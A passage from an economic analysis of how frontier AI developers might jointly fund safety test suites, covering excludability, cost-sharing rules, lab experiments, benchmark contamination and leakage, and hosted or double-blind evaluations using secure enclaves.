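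The developers could make a harsher threat without exclusion by agreeing to spend nothing beyond their voluntary $19 million unless all five sign. Refusing would then leave a developer $56.1 million ahead instead of $72.3 million, so it would sign. But if one did refuse, the other four would not want to carry out the threat. They would each end up $67.9 million ahead by spending $79 million among themselves, which is better for them than the voluntary outcome, even though the fifth would get the results for free. Exclusion matters in the example largely because it lets the four penalize the fifth without giving up the work themselves.

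The calculation also makes all five developers the same size, which hides the people whom exclusion hurts most directly.

### Small developers and new rivals

A sixth, smaller developer might value the work at 2·ln(1 + *G*), a tenth of what the others do. At a total of 99, the suite is worth $9.2 million to it. With excludability at 0.22, exclusion would deprive it of about $2.0 million of that value, so it would pay no more than that. A flat fee of $19.8 million would shut it out, and so would an equal sixth of the cost, $16.5 million. Nobody would gain from excluding it, because serving it would cost the pool nothing. With full excludability, it would lose the entire $9.2 million. Better excludability therefore helps to collect from the large developers but increases the loss to any developer that the fee still keeps out.

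Tiered fees avoid most of this loss. If the six developers pay in proportion to what the work is worth to them, each large one pays $19.4 million and the small one pays $1.9 million. Each developer then pays about 21% of what the work is worth to it, so excludability of 0.22 is enough for all six. The small developer joins, and each large one pays $0.4 million less than before.

Nobody outside a developer knows how much the testing is worth to it, and a large developer would like to pay the small developer's price. A pool would therefore have to base its price tiers on something visible, such as revenue or spending on computing, but neither closely tracks the value of testing. For instance, a new company with a highly capable model and few customers would pay too little under a revenue scale.

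Rivalry creates a problem that tiers cannot solve. Let each of the five members lose a share *d* of whatever an entrant gains. Admission is worth *e* · *V*<sub>*s*</sub> to the small developer, where *V*<sub>*s*</sub> is its $9.2 million, so it will pay no more than that. The members together lose 5*d* · *e* · *V*<sub>*s*</sub> and will not admit it for less. A fee that suits both sides exists only if

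5*d* ≤ 1.

The limit on *d* doesn't depend on excludability or the entrant's size. When *d* is 10 cents per dollar, as assumed earlier, the members lose $1.0 million by admitting the small developer, and any fee between that and $2.0 million benefits everyone. At 25 cents they lose $2.5 million, and no fee works. With ten members, the limit falls from 20 cents to 10, so a club becomes more reluctant to admit rivals as it grows. If safety work gives as little competitive edge as *The Singapore Consensus* says, this will matter little. If the edge is larger, members may turn away an entrant that was willing to pay its share of the cost.

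### Pricing a good that costs nothing to share

Samuelson doubted that anyone should charge for such goods. In a passage quoted by Norman (2002) in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, he asked why a family that would enjoy a television programme should be kept out when one more family tuning in costs the broadcaster nothing. Demsetz (1970) argued in *The Private Production of Public Goods* that private producers that can exclude non-payers can supply public goods efficiently by charging different customers different prices for the same good. The tiered fees above follow that logic and have the same weakness, because a customer who knows that a high stated value brings a high price will understate it.

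Moulin (1994), in *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods*, first considered goods from which nobody can be excluded, and found a rule that gives users no reason to understate how much they want. Each user reports how much of the good it wants, the group builds the smallest amount requested, and everyone pays an equal share. No user or group of users gains by lying, and nobody regrets taking part. Moulin proved that no other rule that treats all users alike has both properties. In the example, the small developer pays a sixth of each dollar and wants spending to stop when 2/(1 + *G*) = 1/6, at $11 million. That is the smallest request, so the six build a suite for $11 million, less than the large developers would have spent voluntarily.

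With exclusion, the group can build more than the smallest request and restrict each developer to the part it asked for. Under *serial cost sharing*, all six developers split the cost of the first $11 million, and the five large ones split the cost of everything beyond it. The large developers want more until their marginal benefit, 20/(1 + *G*), falls to their 1/5 share of the cost, which happens at a total of $99 million. Every developer pays about $1.8 million for the first part, and each large one pays another $17.6 million for the rest. The small developer may use only the first part.

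A developer's bill depends on its own request and on requests smaller than its own, so it cannot shift costs onto others by asking for less. If it did ask for less, it would only lose access to work that it values at more than its share of the cost. Dearden (1998), in *Serial cost sharing of excludable public goods*, extended Moulin's results to general cost functions and stressed that this partial exclusion is important for reducing free riding.

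To keep developers truthful, serial cost sharing gives the small developer $5.0 million of value instead of the $9.2 million it would get from full access, and nobody gains from the difference. These figures also assume perfect exclusion. If 78% of the upper part's value leaked, a large developer would do better by requesting a smaller suite and getting the leaked value for free. Serial cost sharing therefore needs much better exclusion than the joining condition does, because it has to protect each tier separately.

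Equal shares can also prevent a group from building something worthwhile. *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods* (Gailmard and Palfrey, 2005) gives the example of a project that costs 102 and is worth 90, 45 and 29 to three users, or 164 in total. No user will pay the full 102, only the first will pay 51 to split it two ways, and the last will not pay 34 to split it three ways. The project therefore fails under the serial rule, although the first user could cover the last user's shortfall of 5 and still benefit.

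### Results that need a crowd

Much of the theory concerns what happens as the number of users grows without limit. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a project that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows what it is worth to them. As the group grows, the probability that it agrees to a worthwhile project falls to zero. One person's claim hardly affects the outcome in a large group, so everyone has reason to claim a low value and let others pay.

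Norman's 2004 paper looks for the best voluntary scheme that covers its own costs when users know how much they value the good but the supplier does not. Without exclusion, such a scheme cannot collect more from keen users than from the least interested one. If the supplier can exclude people and there are many users, the best scheme is very nearly a fixed fee. Anyone who pays it gets access, and the supplier builds the good if the fees cover the cost.

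In a large population whose values for a good are spread evenly between nothing and $1, a 20-cent fee brings in four-fifths of people and exactly covers a cost of 16 cents per head. The remaining fifth are excluded, even though serving them would cost nothing extra. If the good costs 30 cents per head, it doesn't get built, even though it is worth 50 cents to the average person, because no fee can raise more than 25 cents per head. A profit-maximizing supplier would charge 50 cents in the first case and exclude half the population. Norman finds that such a supplier generally excludes too many people and, where it can choose how much to build, also builds too little, which is a reason for caution about leaving a shared suite to a single commercial host. Norman notes in the published version that fixed fees should differ between groups when the supplier can see characteristics that go with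 higher values. Otherwise, everyone should pay the average cost.

These results don't fit a handful of developers well. Each of the five pays a fifth of the cost and knows that its refusal may shrink the project, so it has more influence, and more reason to offer something, than one person in a crowd. Norman also assumes that the cost rises in step with the number of users, which keeps each user's share substantial, but a test suite costs about the same whether five developers use it or fifty. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003) shows that if the cost stays fixed and there is a limit to how much of the good is worth having, a large group comes close to the best amount without excluding anyone, because each person owes almost nothing. There are too few frontier developers for this result to apply either. Moulin's rule and the joining condition hold for groups of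 any size, but neither identifies the best arrangement for a small group with private information. Experiments with small groups are probably the better guide to that.

### Experiments with small groups

Bchir and Willinger (2009), in *Do clubs foster provision success?*, tested about the smallest entry fee possible. They put 132 students at the University of Montpellier into fixed groups of four for 25 rounds. In each round, every student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common account. If the total in the account reached a threshold, each member received half a token for every token in it. If it fell short, the contributors lost what they had put in. In the club version, only students who put in at least one token could receive a return, so the entry fee was one token.

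| Threshold, tokens | Average contribution without fee | Average contribution with fee | Rounds reaching threshold without fee | Rounds reaching threshold with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.95 | 5.78 | 41.3% | 73.5% |
| 30 | 6.44 | 7.83 | 39.7% | 67.7% |
| 60 | 8.21 | 7.15 | 39.0% | 30.0% |

At the two lower thresholds, the fee worked mainly by getting more members to contribute. With a threshold of 15, all four members contributed in 79% of rounds, compared with 17% without the fee. Contributors gave less on average, 6.15 tokens instead of 8.68, because a few generous members no longer made up for the rest. The published version, *Does a membership fee foster successful public good provision?* (Bchir and Willinger, 2013), also reports that the fee delays failures.

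At the highest threshold, which required three-quarters of the group's tokens, the fee did not help. Only four groups played each version, so the fall from 39% to 30% could be chance, but students earned significantly less with the fee. The club could shut out members and still collect too little from the others to succeed.

Bchir and Willinger also ran the two easier games with the fee replaced by a promise to refund contributions if the group missed the threshold. Groups reached it in 80.0% and 69.3% of rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from the results with exclusion. The students faced a trivial fee and complete exclusion if they didn't pay it, whereas developers would face a fee of millions and still get most of the benefit if they didn't pay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small entry requirement changes behaviour, but weak evidence that excludability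 of 0.22 could support a payment of $19.8 million.

Other experiments with minimum contributions support the same conclusion and the same warning. In *An Experimental Investigation of Excludable Public Goods*, Swope (2002) had players contribute to a good with no threshold and excluded those who gave less than a minimum. Contributions rose in most cases, but welfare did not always rise with them, because excluded players lost the use of a good that could have served them at no cost. Where players failed to coordinate, both contributions and welfare fell. According to Bchir and Willinger's summary of this work, welfare could suffer when the minimum was high and the return on contributions was low. A fee set for the largest developers might likewise reduce welfare in a group that includes smaller ones.

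Exclusion can be partial. Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servátka (2017) ranked group members by their contributions and gave the highest contributors a larger share of the good and the lowest a smaller one. The median player contributed everything throughout the game. Everyone received some of the good, but anyone who slipped down the ranking received less. A pool of developers could, for example, give earlier results to members who pay more, though competition for rank works less well if some members are ten times the size of others.

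Some control over membership seems to help. Cinyabuguma and colleagues (2005), who studied groups that could vote to expel members, describe earlier work in which people could join any group they liked. Cooperative players could not protect themselves from free riders, and little cooperation survived.

Gailmard and Palfrey report the most awkward result for exclusion. They randomly assigned subjects, mostly students at Pasadena City College, to groups of three. A project cost 102, and a die roll set each subject's private value for it at 29, 45 or 90. Some groups used serial cost sharing, which could exclude a member. Others made pledges. If the pledges reached 102, the project went ahead, everybody in the group could use it, and each member got back a proportional share of any excess. If the pledges fell short, nobody paid.

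About 85% of choices under serial cost sharing were truthful, as the design intended. But the groups using it captured only 68.4% of the available gains, compared with 83.6% for the groups that made pledges and excluded nobody. Most of the gap came from groups whose members had unequal values. When the three values were 90, 45 and 29, pledging captured 59.5% of the gains and serial cost sharing 19.1%. People understated their values when pledging, but the advantage of letting a member with a high value pay more outweighed this. When the organisers kept excess pledges instead of returning them, subjects pledged less and the groups captured 69.1% of the gains.

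Gailmard and Palfrey conjecture that serial cost sharing would have the advantage in larger groups, where free riding is worse, and that a version of pledging that excludes the lowest bidders would do better still. Their subjects also had to pay what they pledged and had no commercial reason to want others excluded. Even so, for three to six developers of different sizes, binding pledges with a money-back guarantee may raise as much as a fee that excludes those who don't pay, and would exclude nobody.

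### When the least careful developer sets the risk

The calculations so far count what an excluded developer loses. Its exclusion may also harm the developers that paid. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute, and that other rules are possible. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts. Under the *weakest-link* rule, only the smallest does:

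*X* = min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>).

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

Paying for a test suite resembles contributing to an ordinary summation good, or even a best-shot good, because one excellent suite can make a second redundant. Using the suite may be closer to a weakest-link good, because all developers, including those that had tested carefully, might lose customers and face emergency laws if one developer's model caused a disaster. A club that withholds its tests from a non-payer would then increase the risk to its own members.

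Even a small increase in risk can make members prefer giving the suite away to excluding a developer that won't pay. If an incident at the small developer would cost each of the five members $500 million, and going without the suite raises the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point, each member's expected loss is roughly $0.5 million, or $2.5 million for all five. That is more than the small developer's tiered fee of $1.9 million, so if it refuses to pay, the members are better off giving it the suite. The small developer can work this out too, which gives it a reason to refuse. The threat is more credible against one of the five large developers. Its fee is $19.8 million, so exclusion would have to raise the chance of an incident by about one percentage point before the other four preferred giving it the suite. However, a large developer's untested model might well add that much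 risk.

The weakest-link case may overstate the problem. Risk depends on more than the carelessness of the worst developer. Several moderately careless developers can be more dangerous together, and a small developer with a weak model may not be able to cause much harm. Free access also does not ensure that a developer will run the tests or act on the results, and Casper and colleagues' search for documented responses to outside findings gives little reason to assume that it would. A club might therefore waive the fee without gaining any safety.

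Weakest-link goods also have an advantage, because no one can rely on the efforts of others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Developers that believed they were in a weakest-link situation might therefore test properly without any threat. But *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg) shows that when participants know only their own costs, the group can settle at several levels of protection, and even the best of these is inefficient. The weakest developer may be the one for which testing is most expensive. An access fee makes testing more expensive still, so the members might do better to subsidise that developer's testing.

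Members who weigh a fee against their own expected losses also ignore everyone else's. If exclusion raises the chance of an incident by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the five members together expect to lose $0.25 million, so they will hold out for the $1.9 million fee. But if the incident would do $50 billion of damage to the public, the expected harm from holding out is $5 million.

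## Which parts can be withheld, and how quickly they leak

In the five-developer example, fees could finance a $99 million pool if a developer that refused to pay lost at least 22% of the work's value. The example treated the work as a single good, but the parts of a real testing programme differ widely in how easily they can be withheld. An evaluator can keep a secret test item from a developer, but not a method its staff already know. Nobody has measured how much of each part's value a non-payer would lose, so the ratings below are judgements. "High" means probably more than half of the value, and "low" probably less than 22%.

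| Part | Excludability | How a non-payer can get it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | High, but lower after each run | Records of prompts from earlier tests; staff who change employer |
| Published items | None | Downloading them |
| Test software | Low | Free alternatives; writing its own |
| Methods | Low | Papers, talks, staff who change employer |
| Red-team findings | High at first, then low | Rivals' visible repairs; its own probing |
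| Expert staff | High | Hiring them away |
| Computing | Complete | Buying its own elsewhere |
| Right to state a result | High | Claiming it falsely |

The owner of held-out test items controls access by keeping them secret, and a non-payer that wants equivalent items has to pay experts to write them. Use weakens this control because running an item on a model shows it to whoever operates the model. Copyright may let the owner of published items sue someone who reprints them, but it does not remove the items from a model that has already trained on them.

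Withholding test software does a non-payer little harm while libraries such as Inspect are free. An evaluator also has a reason to disclose its software. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies threats to the validity of scores, points out that a score depends on the test software and on how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, as well as on the model itself. Keeping test items private removes only one cause of inflated scores, so readers need to know something about the other conditions to interpret even a result free of contamination.

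Methods, such as ways of choosing tasks or training graders, are hard to withhold because staff remember them and other scientists want to read about them before trusting a result. A red-team finding is easy to keep secret until someone acts on it. Experts' hours and computing are rivalrous, so anyone who doesn't pay goes without them. But a fee for an expert's hour helps fund shared test items only if the seller charges more than the hour costs.

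The right to state an evaluator's result hardly leaks. A developer could obtain every item in a suite, run them and publish the score, but it could not truthfully say that the evaluator had tested its model. The right needs legal protection because a developer could make that claim falsely. The right is worth only as much as the evaluator's name is to customers, insurers or regulators.

### How the parts leak

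Publication is the fastest way for test material to leak, and is usually deliberate, as with Cybench. It often contaminates training data, because developers collect that data from the web, where test items, answers and discussions of both accumulate. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith, and recommends that benchmark builders keep some items back.

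SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, shows how quickly leaked answers can end a test's usefulness. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three engineers had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. Its researchers had questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. The solutions were already public when OpenAI assembled the set, so this test was more exposed than one that experts write from scratch.

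Secret items can leak while a test is running, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt and could train on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where users submit a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test drawn from similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. A private suite of a few hundred items would probably reveal much less, but the developer would see all of them in the first full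 run unless a contract or the host's way of running the test prevented it.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change employer. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 American lines of manufacturing how firms learn about their rivals' technology. On a scale from 1 to 7, the managers rated hiring a rival's research staff at just over 4, about the same as publications and technical meetings. The firm's own research scored highest, at 4.8 for production processes and 5.0 for products. Staff also share knowledge without changing jobs. Engineers often need specialised knowledge that nobody has published, and von Hippel (1988) observes in *The Sources of Innovation* that their counterparts at competing firms are most likely to have it.

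A developer can also learn from a rival's product. If the rival's model starts refusing a kind of request it used to answer, an observer can guess that somebody found a weakness there. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, managers rated taking apart a rival's product at 4.8 as a way to learn about new products, but at 4.1 as a way to learn about new processes. A test suite that stays in the laboratory is more like a process, so it should be easier to keep secret than a red-team finding that leads to a visible repair, which is like a product.

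### How much contamination changes scores

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original test questions with their accuracy on paraphrases. A model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the questions should do better on the originals. They first tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test material. After correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases, training on the test itself gave models an advantage of 18.7 percentage points on the original questions. Models trained only on the legitimate training material showed no advantage.

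They then ranked 47 public models by the original questions and by the paraphrases. The two orders were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination seemed to raise most models' scores by similar amounts. Similarly, in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, ability on public and private items had a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. Given these results, buyers who cared only about rankings would have little reason to pay for secret items.

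Leakage looks worse in more recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced complete questions and reference answers that the prompt did not contain. Giving no credit for those items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking. The public models that Xiao and Cheng studied belong to older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the newer study is probably the better guide to current practice.

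A gap between public and private scores needs careful interpretation. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half, but the paper treats these gaps as a reason to check further rather than as proof of memorisation. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, provides a cleaner baseline because its designers matched the released and secret parts closely. Each of 13 models scored within 0.16 points of the same result on both parts, so a large gap later would suggest training on the released part. The paper also cites GSM1k, a private rebuild of a public arithmetic test, on which several model families scored up to 13% lower than on the original.

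For safety, the absolute score often matters more than the ranking, because a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release compares its score with a threshold. An error of 19 points matters even if every rival's score has the same error. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous abilities, and safer than it is in a test of safeguards. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one safety filter scored 57.2 points lower on unpublished prompts than on published ones, although the unpublished prompts were also subtler. A developer that benefits from a flattering score has little reason to pay for a fresh test, so much of the demand for held-out items may have to come from customers and regulators who want an accurate score.

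### A model of decay and renewal

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put contamination and technical progress into one model. A model's score *s* equals its true quality *q* plus a systematic bias *ξ* and some noise:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*.

*B* is the benchmark's validity, and halving it doubles the noise. Validity is a weighted sum of the discriminating power of the items, meaning how well each one separates strong models from weak ones. An item's discriminating power is

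*φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is the item's exposure to contamination or to deliberate preparation for the test. The function *φ* peaks when difficulty equals capability, because an item that every model solves, or that none does, cannot tell them apart.

An item of exactly the right difficulty keeps 60% of its power when its exposure, *z*, is 0.4. Secrecy protects only the factor (1 − *z*). It doesn't stop items from becoming too easy, so even a perfectly secret suite loses power as models improve.

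The producer of a benchmark captures only a share *α* of its value to society, so it invests too little, for the same reason that a developer deciding alone does. *α* is usually smaller than excludability, because a producer cannot charge the general public for being safer. In the five-developer example, the public gains as much as the five companies together. With excludability of 0.22, a producer that charged each developer the most that developer would pay would capture 11% of the total value. It would maximise its profit by spending until 22/(1 + *G*) = 1, which gives $21 million, barely more than the developers would spend voluntarily. With the same excludability, members of a pool who agreed in advance to cover costs could raise spending to $99 million. A low *α* is therefore a serious objection to leaving the work to a profit-seeking host, but a weaker objection to a pool.

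Over time, validity follows the rule

*B*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = [1 − *δ*(*c*, *z*)]*B*<sub>*t*</sub> + *A*(*H*, *I*, *a*).

The first term is the validity that remains from the previous period. The decay rate *δ* rises with the capability of the best models and with exposure. The second term, *A*, is the validity added by renewal. It rises with access to expert item writers (*H*), investment (*I*) and the accountability of the institution that runs the benchmark (*a*). Suppose a suite has 100 units of validity and loses 40% a year. Its owner must add 40 units a year to keep it at 100. If the owner adds nothing, 60 units remain after one year and 36 after two.

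Publishing items raises *z*, which speeds up decay, while publishing procedures raises *a*, which improves renewal. These procedures include who governs the benchmark, how they choose experts and check for contamination, and when they retire items. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping live items secret and everything about the institution open. That suits a scheme funded by fees, since live items are the easiest part for an owner to withhold and methods tend to leak anyway.

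However, Esposito and Zhang assume the signs that give the two kinds of publication opposite effects, and their model leaves out ways in which either sign could be wrong. Their definition of exposure includes preparing a model for a test's format or scoring rule, which a detailed account of methods could make easier, yet in the equations *z* depends only on the publication of items. Publishing items can also improve a benchmark by letting outsiders find its mistakes. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, it found material faults in 59.4% of them, even though three engineers had already approved each one. A secret suite may contain as many errors and have far fewer people looking for them. Publishing items after they are retired would recover part of this benefit with little downside.

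The paper's only data concern the scarcity of experts and come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. More than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. This is consistent with hard test items costing more and more to replace. But micro1 sells expert labour and benefits if customers think it is scarce, and its figures mix evaluation with training work. The figures also don't measure *α*, which Esposito and Zhang list among the quantities that nobody has yet estimated.

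### How many months a secret lasts

The best-known measurements of industrial leakage are about forty years old. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, collected data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year. Levin and colleagues report that the median answer for new products was six to twelve months in nine of the ten industries Mansfield surveyed.

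A firm that learns how a product works still has to spend time and money copying it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that imitating 48 new products took on average about 70% of the time and 65% of the cost of the original. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds longer delays, typically 3.3 years for science to pass between firms, but it measures citations, which appear only after the second firm has done and published its own work. AI researchers publish quickly and move among a small number of companies, so evaluation methods may leak in less than a year.

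Whether a year is long depends on how soon the knowledge loses its value. Suppose its value halves every *h* months, and it stays completely secret for *L* months and then becomes free to everyone. A non-payer misses everything it was worth before the leak, so excludability over its lifetime is

*e* = 1 − 2<sup>−*L*/*h*</sup>.

| Value halves every | Leaks after 1 month | Leaks after 6 months | Leaks after 12 months |
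|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 12 months | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 60 months | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Test items whose value halves every year reach the required 0.22 if they stay secret for a little over four months. A method whose value halves every five years would have to stay secret for more than 21 months, much longer than Mansfield's estimate for the workings of a new process. This is the main reason for rating methods low and held-out items high.

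### Fresh items as a service

When work loses its value quickly, a non-payer loses a larger share of that value, but not a larger dollar amount. Suppose two pieces of work are each worth $1 million a month to a developer when new, and both leak after a year. If the value halves every year, a non-payer loses $8.7 million of a total of $17.3 million. If it halves every five years, the non-payer loses $11.2 million of $86.6 million. The owner could charge slightly more for the longer-lasting piece and would not have to replace it so soon.

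Decay also helps to finance the work because customers have to come back. Once a finished document has leaked, its owner has nothing left to withhold, but next year's items have yet to be built. Members can therefore threaten to exclude a non-payer from them more credibly than in the earlier example, where the payers were tempted to admit a latecomer at a discount. A developer can also judge the next batch by the last one, so being unable to see the new items in advance is less likely to make it turn down good work.

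Evaluators still need new test items even if they check for leaks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that every method of detecting contamination can find past exposure, but none can guarantee that a test will stay clean. Rewording old items may not be enough. Xiao and Cheng examined models that had trained on paraphrases of a test. Comparing the original questions with the paraphrases did not reveal the contamination, but newly written questions did, with a gap of 33.4 points. An evaluator that sells new items is therefore selling something non-payers cannot easily make from last year's leaked set.

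### Findings that lose their value once fixed

Red-team findings also lose value, but they are harder to charge for than test suites. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge a piece of information before seeing it, and afterwards has no reason to pay. The seller of a test suite can show a few sample items, but if a finding fits in one sentence, any sample gives away the whole product. Once the buyer has fixed the weakness, it needs nothing more from the seller.

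Suppose a finding loses half its value to a developer each year, as new models replace the affected ones, and it leaks a month after the first developer's repair becomes visible. If the seller releases it only when that repair appears, excludability is about 0.06, so a developer would pay at most 6% of what the finding is worth. Quiet repairs would delay the leak, and few developers publicly document their responses to outside findings. But others may find the same weakness through their own testing. Findings about dangerous abilities can keep their value longer, because a developer may be able to restrict such an ability without removing it, and will want to check for it again in its next model.

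A pool could sell early notice of a continuing stream of findings, which would restore the recurring demand. But the subscription would be worth buying because non-payers get the findings months later, and during those months people using their models would remain exposed to known weaknesses. Alternatively, the pool could charge members for the search and give serious findings to every affected developer at once. Members would then be paying mainly for a say in which models and kinds of weakness the testers examine first, and that private benefit would have to be worth the fee.

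## Hosted tests and gated access

An evaluator can sell the use of secret test items without handing them over by running the test itself, an arrangement called a *hosted test*. The evaluator and the developer first agree who may see the prompts and answers, what the developer may say about the result and when anyone may publish it. The developer then supplies a copy of the model or, more often, an interface for sending it prompts. The evaluator runs the items, grades the answers and reports a score to the developer, perhaps with a description of the failures.

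The evaluator can charge for each run, for a year's subscription, or for testing a model before its release. Suppose a suite costs $2 million a year to maintain and five developers each test four models a year. The evaluator could cover this by charging $100,000 per run plus computing costs, or $400,000 per developer for a subscription. A fee per run discourages developers from testing again after they change a model, even though the extra run costs the evaluator little. A subscription removes that deterrent, but a developer with unlimited runs can keep adjusting its model until the score rises, even if it never sees the test items. Developers would probably pay most for frequent early testing, which also makes a secret suite unreliable fastest.

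A developer that does not pay gets no official score and no early warning of its model's weaknesses. It can still use any practice items the evaluator has published, and it may even get an unofficial score for free, because the evaluator can test a model that is on sale as any customer could. The evaluator has a reason to do this, since readers of a model comparison want it to cover all the important models. Leaving out developers that do not pay gives them a reason to pay the fee, but it also makes the comparison less useful.

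### Keeping prompts from the model's owner

A developer can read any prompt sent to its own servers. An evaluator could prevent this by running its own copy of the model, but developers guard their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because weights are expensive to produce and could be misused. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unprotected weights to keep a benchmark secret.

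The cheapest remedy is a contract that bars the developer from keeping the prompts. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, requires one from every company whose model it tests. It still expects limited leakage over time, and an evaluator has no simple way to check that a developer has deleted the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, written for Google DeepMind by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), says such contracts have long kept prompts confidential. All three also worked on *Double Blind Evals*, which acknowledges that contracts can fail to stop accidental leaks into training data. Prompts can also leak through a model's own tools. ARC Prize does not let models search the web during its tests, because a search query could contain part of a secret task.

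An evaluator can also replace test items before they leak too widely. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year and has to pay for new tasks each time. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep a separate set of items that never reaches a developer's servers. ARC Prize uses its fully private tasks in a competition where programs run without internet access. Its 2025 rules note that this excludes models such as GPT and Claude, which run only on their owners' servers. The best-protected items therefore cannot test the models that most concern a safety evaluator.

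Secure computing tries to hide the prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator at the same time. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed that the two sides encrypt the benchmark and the model and send both to a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running there, which lets both sides check the program before they send it anything secret. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

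1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares its test items and grading code.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise on.
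5. Each uploads its code and its secret material.
6. Each reads the other's code, in which the owner may black out secret passages. Software confirms that those passages call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on, or to both.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single graphics chip. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute had used no secret material, running GPT-2, an old public model, on five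 rows of a public biology dataset.

Computing is no longer the main expense. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an enclave on an ordinary processor for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The same number of processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61, and a graphics chip cost $0.12. Using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave multiplied it again by 2.2. The graphics chip in the Google pilot has its own enclave. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for it, and found that legal agreements and code review were now the bottleneck. Donors had already paid for much of the software. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits several years of support from Coefficient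 Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.

The pilot still required a good deal of trust. Google could not rebuild Gemini's software from open components in the time available, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model under test, and its services verified the signed fingerprint.

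Hiding the prompts also makes the test less useful for fixing the model, because a developer that receives only a score learns little about what went wrong. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor its own model's responses. The evaluator could share some of the prompts the model failed, but it would then have to retire them from the test.

| Remedy | Main cost | What stays exposed |
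|---|---|---|
| No-retention agreement | Negotiating with each developer | Every prompt, if the developer breaks or mishandles its promise |
| Regular replacement | Paying experts for each new version | The current version, from its first run |
| Separate offline set | Extra items and a place to run submitted programs | Very little, but most commercial models cannot take the test |
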